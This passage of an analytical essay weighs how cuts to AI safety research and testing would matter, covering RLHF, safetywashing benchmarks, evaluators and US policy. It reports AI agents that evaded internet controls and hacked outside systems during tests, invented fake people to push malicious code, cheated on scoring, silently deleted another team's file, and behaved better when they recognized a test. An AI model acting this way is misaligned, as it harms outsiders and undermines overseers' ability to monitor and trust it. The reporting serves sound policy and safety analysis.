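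ChatGPT had come out shortly before, and critics replied that its success showed how much RLHF mattered. One estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of AI investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. That was 2–5% of total AI investment in 2023, which the same critic put at $200–500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that share, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AI perhaps three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment. Combined with Christiano's guess, that implies an acceleration of 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect, if ChatGPT had set off a race between companies.

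They disagreed mainly about whether imitation would have worked nearly as well. OpenAI had released one model trained on good answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, though their training data may have differed too. A critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was another commenter's guess.

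The critic also argued that no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, but DeepMind had already used RLHF in its Sparrow chatbot. Some of the method's inventors worked at DeepMind, though, so Sparrow doesn't show that other companies would have come up with RLHF on their own.

The later spread of RLHF suggests that Christiano underrated its commercial value. But the size of the spillover depends on how much later similar products would have arrived without safety researchers, and the spread of RLHF doesn't show that.

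One way to judge a safety method that also speeds up AI development is to compare the preparation time safety researchers lose with the work it saves them. A method that brings dangerous AI forward by three weeks is still worthwhile if it saves them more than three weeks of work. By this measure, RLHF probably did more good than harm if it sped up AI by only a few weeks, since so much later safety work builds on it, but probably did more harm than good if it started a race that brought dangerous AI forward by a year.

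A cut made today can prevent future spillovers but can't undo the one from RLHF. Future spillovers are probably small on average because safety researchers are a small part of the industry. In Olson's rough count, they made up 3.4% of the staff at four leading developers. If all of them switched to making AI more capable, the number of other staff would grow by about 3.5%. The percentage increase in research staff would be larger, because many employees work in sales or administration. But most safety researchers aren't trying to make AI more capable, so their accidental contribution should usually be smaller than their numbers suggest, although a single project can contribute much more, as RLHF did.

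### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some research raises a safety score without making AI safer than it would have become anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how common this might be by checking whether more capable models automatically score higher on safety benchmarks.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including math and medical questions, into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models. It captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

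A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and zero means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
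|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering expert science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
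| Not repeating a user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked general capability, and many of them also tracked the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its scores by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. For example, Google DeepMind reported results on a set of bias questions as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

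These results suggest that some cuts to safety research would do little harm. If models get better at avoiding misconceptions as they get larger, companies will solve much of that problem without any safety research. But larger models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so those problems will probably get worse unless someone works on them.

But a high correlation doesn't prove that research on a topic is useless. The Brier score, which combines accuracy with calibration (knowing how likely an answer is to be right), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it can still show whether a new technique improves one model's calibration. The study also covered only models from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's, and excluded interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability is one of the biggest topics in safety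 research, so the study can't show what share of the whole field is mislabeled.

Later experiments support the study's distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a hacking test from the UK institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often attacked people outside the task, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A model like this could do well on a test of moral knowledge and still be dangerous.

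### When only careful developers take precautions

Safety research can also change which company leads the race to build powerful AI. Suppose researchers find that new models need an extra month of testing, but no law requires it. Only careful developers add the month. The reckless ones get ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones faster. Eventually, one of the developers most likely to cause a disaster is in the lead.

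The claim that reckless developers adopt fewer precautions has the most support. DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than US models in the US center's 2025 tests, and xAI had only two or three safety staff in Olson's count.

It is less clear that precautions slow developers down. Some, such as RLHF, make models easier to sell. Others take time, but skipping them can cause longer delays. After its models attacked outside systems during tests in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, which it said caused significant costs and delays. It could probably have avoided much of that delay by using its existing monitoring during the tests.

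A lead doesn't depend only on caution either. DeepSeek's earlier models had weaker safeguards, yet by the US center's estimate, the company was about eight months behind the best US models in May 2026. The gap probably has more to do with chips and money than with safety, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that a month of extra testing is often too little to decide who leads.

Safety research makes careful developers' models safer, even if it also helps reckless developers get ahead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building the first very powerful AI and a reckless rival has the other 40%. The careful company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's would have a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 18%. If research halves the risk from the careful company's AI to 5%, the overall risk rises only if the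 new precautions lower that company's chance of building the AI first by more than 12 percentage points, to below 48%.

The argument is strongest for expensive safeguards that reduce risk only slightly, and weakest for research that makes safeguards cheaper, because more developers will then use them. It is also a better argument for regulation than for cutting safety research, because a rule that applies to every developer removes the advantage of skipping a precaution, and regulators need research to know which precautions to require.

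### Accidents during tests

In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and the UK institute acted against people and organizations outside the tests. To find out what the models could do at their most dangerous, the testers had switched off or left out some of the safeguards that protect the public.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to try to cheat by finding answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*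 (2026).

The models persisted even when they had little hope of solving a task by honest means. The agents set up an unauthorized message board to help one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company believes the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed some warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious those signs were.

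OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and monitors the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

The UK institute (AISI) found its own problem on July 28. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure a volunteer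 into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The tests had no purpose-built live monitoring, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible. The institute admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most testing about two months later with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

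Anthropic also found four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during hacking tests. All four tests came from the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). By the end of August, a first scan by METR (2026) had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its own evaluations.

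These accidents justify pausing particular tests, but they are weak evidence that developers should test less overall. OpenAI's models first reached the internet in May during training, and the company would have trained them even without safety tests. Customers also increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision, as AISI (2026) pointed out in an October follow-up, so the danger extends beyond testing. A developer that tested less would still have a model willing to attack outsiders, but would be less likely to know about the problem.

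More resources would have helped with some of the failures. Extra staff can check a test's setup, watch it as it runs and review old decisions about internet access. The UK institute needed several teams and help from the national cybersecurity agency to make its tests safer. The US center is so small that a similar effort could stop much of its other work. But money alone isn't enough. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, already had a suitable monitoring system and failed to use it.

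METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its proposal would mean more safety research. Republican senator Jim Banks also cited the incidents when he asked for more oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

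Testing organizations can also become targets for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A theft could do more harm when an organization can access unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off, so it has to spend some of its budget on security.

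### Tests that give false confidence

A safety test can add to risk even if nothing goes wrong while it runs, because the developer may overestimate how many dangerous models it catches. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and will release it only if that chance is below 5%. Without a test, the developer waits. With a test that it believes catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the developer concludes from a pass that the chance of danger has fallen to about 2%, and releases the model. But if the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, the chance is still about 8%, and the developer has released a model it would otherwise have held back.

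The developer trusts the test too much. If it knew how weak the test was, it would still wait to release the model. Even the weak test helps a developer that would have released the model anyway, because it catches one dangerous model in five.

A partial cut to testing can therefore be worse than a complete one. If testers lose most of their staff but the developer still relies on a pass as much as before, the chance of releasing a dangerous model in this example rises from 2% to 8%. If testing stops altogether, the developer delays the release.

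This may not happen often now because releases don't depend much on outside tests, as the launches of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 suggest. False confidence may do more harm among customers and officials, who know less about a test's weaknesses. For example, a customer who had seen only the test of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 would have thought its safeguards were much stronger than they were.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in experiments that followed the UK incident, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models were better trained or recognized the test. If they did recognize it, their results are weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use.

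Testers can mistakenly dismiss a bad result because the model thought its victims were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often believed this for invalid reasons. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of a real problem.

Research can also create false confidence by fixing only the failures that people notice. A household robot that sometimes injures people won't sell. If researchers fix that fault but miss a rarer and much worse one, the company may sell millions of robots with the worse fault. Critics of RLHF similarly worry that it hides a model's problems without solving them. Christiano replied that researchers can still study these problems in models trained without RLHF, and that companies without RLHF would hide the problems with cruder fixes. This is a good answer for researchers, but customers see only the finished product and may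 still trust it too much.

### Which research adds the most risk

Safety work that makes models better at following instructions or handling long tasks probably advances capabilities the most. It can reduce accidents, but it also makes models more useful, which gives companies a reason to build them faster. Tests of the strongest models' hacking abilities carry the greatest risk of an immediate accident, at least when the models have internet access and few safeguards. Better isolation and live monitoring can prevent most of that risk, and the information from the tests is hard to get any other way.

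The least risk probably comes from work on monitoring and containing AI agents, resisting jailbreaks, removing knowledge of weapons and checking whether tests are reliable. This work does little to make a model more capable, though it can still encourage a company to release a more powerful model sooner, through risk compensation. Interpretability is harder to classify, because understanding how a model works could help researchers make it safer or more capable.

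A budget cut may not remove the riskiest research first. A company has commercial reasons to keep the work that makes its models more useful, and a government institute may be under pressure to keep testing every major model. Both could save money by employing fewer people to monitor tests and check their quality. Those cuts would make accidents and false confidence more likely and reduce the benefits of the research.

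## Whether other funders, companies and AI systems replace what is cut

When a government or company cuts safety research, someone else may fund the same work. The replaced share, meaning how much of the cut they make up, depends on whether a substitute exists, how soon it arrives, and whether it has the same access and independence.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government ends a testing program that costs $10 million a year, and a year later a charity starts spending $6 million a year on a similar one. In the three years after the cut, the charity replaces $12 million of the lost $30 million, or 40%. If its testers can't see models before release and therefore find half as many flaws per dollar, they find only 20% as many flaws as the government program would have.

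### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his associates had launched a charity called the Future Fund that February. It had committed about $160 million in grants by the time its team resigned on November 10, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The team expected that many of those grants would never be paid. The fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety.

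FTX's bankruptcy left grants unpaid, and its creditors might also demand back money that organizations had already received, so those organizations couldn't be sure it was safe to spend. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic shares, but it could sell those to someone else without taking money out of Anthropic.

Within weeks, the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. It eventually recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions and recorded its support for organizations separately. The career grants helped people support themselves, but some grants probably paid for a move to other work and left the original project unfinished.

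FTX's collapse did not increase Open Philanthropy's budget. Open Philanthropy expected to raise its standards and fund a smaller share of the projects it considered, so some of the money it gave to former FTX grantees would otherwise have gone to other people. The share of lost funding that is replaced can therefore be much higher for one project than for the field as a whole.

The field recovered and was much larger by 2025, but this did not help researchers whose salaries stopped in November 2022 unless another donor quickly replaced the funding.

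### What donors could replace now

Donors now have far more money. If Congress stopped funding the US center, Coefficient Giving could replace the lost $10 million with a sum equal to about 2% of the grants it had announced for 2026 by mid-October.

Small grants are hard to replace even when another funder increases its giving by more than the amount cut. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its giving by several times the amount that the Long-Term Future Fund had cut in 2025. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants averaged almost $550,000, enough to support a small organization for a year. An independent researcher who needs $60,000 has to find a donor willing to assess such a small project, or an organization willing to hire them.

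Several donors could also run short of money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. If AI companies lost much of their value, the foundation would have less to give just as the companies were looking to cut spending on their own safety teams.

### When private money replaces public money

In 2004, the US government cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, its defense research agency, from $214 million to $123 million. One reason was that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) tested how such cuts affect research, using records of every grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017.

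One study identified 61 federal programs, each funding a narrow field, whose budgets suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. It compared about 1,300 researchers who had relied on these programs with 16,700 who had relied on programs without such a cut. Before the cuts, the two groups had similar funding, patents and publications. The cuts seem to have come mainly from politics and budget shortfalls, so they are unlikely to reflect a field running out of good ideas.

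On average, the affected programs lost about half their money and recovered within three years. The researchers' total funding fell by 14%, and the effects were concentrated among those who had no recent grant to fall back on. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any. Private sources supplied about 13% of an average researcher's money, so that increase equaled nearly 4% of total funding. By this rough calculation, private funders replaced about a fifth of what the researchers would otherwise have lost.

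The researchers also published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers were mostly basic research and work that would have been widely cited. They were about twice as likely to obtain a patent, but the extra patents were of lower quality. They were about 80% less likely to found a high-tech startup.

Babina and colleagues think the source of the money explains much of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them, while companies tend to claim broad rights in their contracts. When a private company owned one of the patents, that company had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

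AI safety research could become less open in a similar way if companies took over work that governments had funded. Charities are a better substitute in this respect because they usually want their grantees to publish. The study is a loose guide to AI safety, though, because its publication data cover only biomedicine, and AI companies rely less on patents than drug companies do.

### What companies pay for themselves

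Companies have good commercial reasons to fund some safety research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up storage space on a shared system. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that does this, so developers would work on the problem even if every government and charity stopped funding safety research.

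Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. Suppose a new safeguard costs $5 million to develop and would spare the company $3 million in losses and the public $50 million. The safeguard is worth having, but a company that considers only its own losses won't build it. Legal liability, regulation or managers who care about the public can change that decision.

The gaps in companies' published work fit this pattern. Delaney and colleagues found many papers on human feedback, which makes products better, but none mainly about the dangers of AI systems interacting. A disaster caused by several companies' agents acting together might not be any one company's fault, so each has a weak incentive to study the risk. Part of the gap could also exist because companies don't publish all their research.

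Company research is a good substitute for lost work on reliability, jailbreaks and instruction-following, but a poor one for research on rare disasters, comparisons between rival models and anything that might show a model shouldn't be released.

### Private and nonprofit testers

Some testing no longer depends on governments or developers. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including two that measure how well 54 models' safeguards resist jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

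Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and collects new attacks through public contests that have paid over $1 million in prizes.

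Gray Swan tests AI models as they come out. Anyone can buy access to most of them, so a developer would struggle to prevent the tests. If the US center stopped publishing comparisons of models, Gray Swan's tracker could replace much of what buyers would lose. But it can't help a developer fix a flaw before launch, and Gray Swan's testers don't have the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers.

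METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has much more access to unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

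Redactions have already limited what outsiders can learn. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up too. METR still publicly criticized the company that month, saying its August risk report had understated the acceleration. So a tester that depends on a developer for access can still publish unwelcome conclusions, but readers may be unable to check them.

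METR's critics doubt that it can seriously check a company that can withdraw its access at any time. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

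The rules on conflicts of interest also have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, asks in its standard whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who recently left such a company or are about to join one. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet could truthfully answer "No." By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

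None of this proves that a conflict changed any result, and Bak-Coleman cites METR's own report for the job talks. Such ties would also be hard to avoid entirely, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them learned at the companies that build them. A government institute has the same problem when it hires from industry, although its budget doesn't depend on the companies it tests.

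Payment creates a more direct conflict of interest. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, would allow payment that doesn't depend on the findings, and calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Even under these conditions, a company might not rehire a harsh evaluator.

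The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors and draw on fees from developers who opt in. A capable public body would have to run it. Private testers could then take over much of the government's testing, but the government would still have to decide which testers were qualified.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems are the newest possible substitute, and they have improved quickly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have an AI system carry out a research project mostly on its own. Three failed. The fourth, a study of a method for detecting jailbreaks, produced a paper that was accepted at a 2025 conference on AI-written science, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

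By April 2026, AI agents could beat people on a well-defined safety problem. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (trained strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

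If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect training data, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model scores 65% after training on the weak model's judgments, the method has recovered 0.25 of that gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods. The best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 computing power, a shared forum and different starting ideas. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and read one another's results. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. The whole effort cost about $18,000, roughly 5% of IFP's estimate of the yearly cost of a US center employee.

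The comparison somewhat favors the agents, which had about seven times as many working hours as the two people, assuming eight-hour days, and could submit answers for scoring without limit. Their best method was also less effective on other tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap on math problems but only 0.47 on coding. It brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

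An August experiment was closer to the everyday work of a safety team. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Working on one problem at a time, the agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

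For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the researchers. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents made over 150 attempts in one run. The agents' best method on deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%, so that proposal was much better than the average human one.

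In the most practical test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its normal safety training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If this result holds more widely, a developer could lose much of the staff who do this kind of training with little effect on its models' safety scores.

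However, Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it didn't check whether the improvements survived further training on other tasks. The agents also relied heavily on published work. On flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used a single known technique. If fewer researchers publish new methods, agents like these will have less to build on.

The agents sometimes cheated, too. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak model it was supposed to learn from. In August, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it could share the agents' blind spots. But Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended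 to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from researchers at the UK institute, argues that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Nobody can directly measure how a very capable AI would behave once it had real power, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. People make errors in these judgments too, but errors in automated research are likely to be harder to spot.

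The effect of a staff cut depends on which staff go. Ten people on a team might each spend four days a week running experiments and one day checking the results, and each produce one reliable finding a week. If agents take over the experiments and people spend all five days checking, the team can produce 50 findings a week, and losing one person reduces its output by five findings a week instead of one. A manager who sees that agents do most of the experiments might conclude that the team needs fewer people, even though each person has become more valuable.

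Checking could become easier to automate as models improve, and Wen and colleagues hope that progress on supervising strong models with weak ones will help. For now, they expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A cut that spared the people who can design these evaluations would do much less damage than cutting staff at random.

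Cheap automated research also doesn't replace access to unreleased models. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so a university group that lost a grant could run similar experiments on public models for a few tens of thousands of dollars. It couldn't try to fix an unreleased model, as Sonnet 5 did. The same agents can also work on making AI more capable, so if a developer uses them for both, its safety research may fall further behind its capabilities work even as its safety output grows.

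## How governments have weighed secrecy, access limits and budget cuts

Charities can replace a grant that a government cuts, but they can't publish findings it keeps secret or restore access to a model it has closed. US officials restricted publication and access in 2026, mainly because they feared that hostile states and criminals would use AI to attack computers or build weapons. They also proposed sharply cutting the budget of NIST, the agency that houses the US AI testing center, but more than doubling the center's funding. By then, the US and British governments had changed the purpose of their testing bodies.

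### From "safety" to "security" in 2025

Britain moved first, in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented this as a way to protect the public better and said the institute's work would not change, so the government did not acknowledge any harm to research.

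When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recast the US center as CAISI in June 2025, the reasons had more to do with competitiveness. In announcing the change, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center also gained the diplomatic task of resisting foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered unnecessary. NIST renamed the center again in 2026 but still listed that task on the center's page.

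According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, US policy appears to have shifted from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This could be a problem for research on loss of control, because a body that studies only security might overlook the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes when no outsider has attacked or misused it.

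In practice, neither body dropped the subject. Researchers at the UK institute have since studied how automated alignment research could go wrong, and the US center has published advice on handling incidents that happen while developers train and test models. The UK institute also did not shrink after it was renamed, and by 2026 it had several times the US center's money and staff. The losses from the change of purpose seem to have been greatest in topics that officials openly gave up, such as bias.

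### Executive Order 14409

Security worries grew in 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. At first, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to look for such flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies on AI and cybersecurity. Concern about Anthropic's models prompted the order, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

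The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models reach that level.

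A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run essential services. The government helps choose those partners. All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

The order contains no explanation of why the tests must be classified, but there are plausible reasons. A realistic hacking test can reveal which software flaws the government knows about and how its hackers work. Classification also prevents developers from training their models on the test questions.

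Trump left some room for outside research by allowing, but not requiring, the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Senator Ted Budd reads this as leaving that decision to the NSA's director. The wording is ambiguous, though, and the director may have the power to decide only which models qualify.

Officials were more concerned about delays. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the reduction to 30 days because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, according to Global Government Forum. He also said the government would review only models with a big jump in hacking ability, not every new version.

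The order could still give testers more time than they have had. The UK institute's interim findings on Claude Fable 5 came from two or three days of attacks, so 30 days would be a large improvement. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the main benefit as an "early look" at powerful models. But the reviews cover only hacking, so a model dangerous in another way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, might not qualify for review.

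The Congressional Research Service points out other problems. Developers can decline to take part, the government may define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find every danger. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems could also attract attackers. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have to build the tests.

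The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure buildings and government contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but it would provide some of the checking that publication normally allows, while keeping the tests secret.

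### What the US center stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's account. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

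The order doesn't stop the center from publishing, so the halt was a separate decision. The order doesn't name the center and gives NIST only an advisory role. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought Trump had assigned the center's existing work to a new group. When asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, a reply that doesn't address what researchers would lose.

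In the June 26 letter from his office, Senator Budd, a Republican, tried to reconcile publication with the administration's security aims. He accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with the data that AI models learn from. He wanted the NSA to contribute its cybersecurity expertise while the center continued its own research and published it "to the extent possible." He also argued that open findings strengthen the American AI industry by helping private researchers and companies test their models. This is a good reply to an administration that values competitiveness, but it doesn't establish which findings are too dangerous to publish.

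Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in an August letter that the center no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the center to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate," according to the letter, which was published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain by September 1 why officials had blocked reports and why the center had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. Without that documentation, outsiders find it harder to learn which developers have agreed to let the government test their models.

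Khanna's letter also cites a report the center published in July. The center resumed its reports on Chinese models that month, about five weeks after the Journal's story.

The center also still publishes advice on methods. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presented a draft guide. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the president's preferred term for AI.

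The propaganda tests and detailed results on American models do seem to have disappeared from public view. In late 2024, the center and the UK institute published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the center's model assessments since the halt have been of Chinese models.

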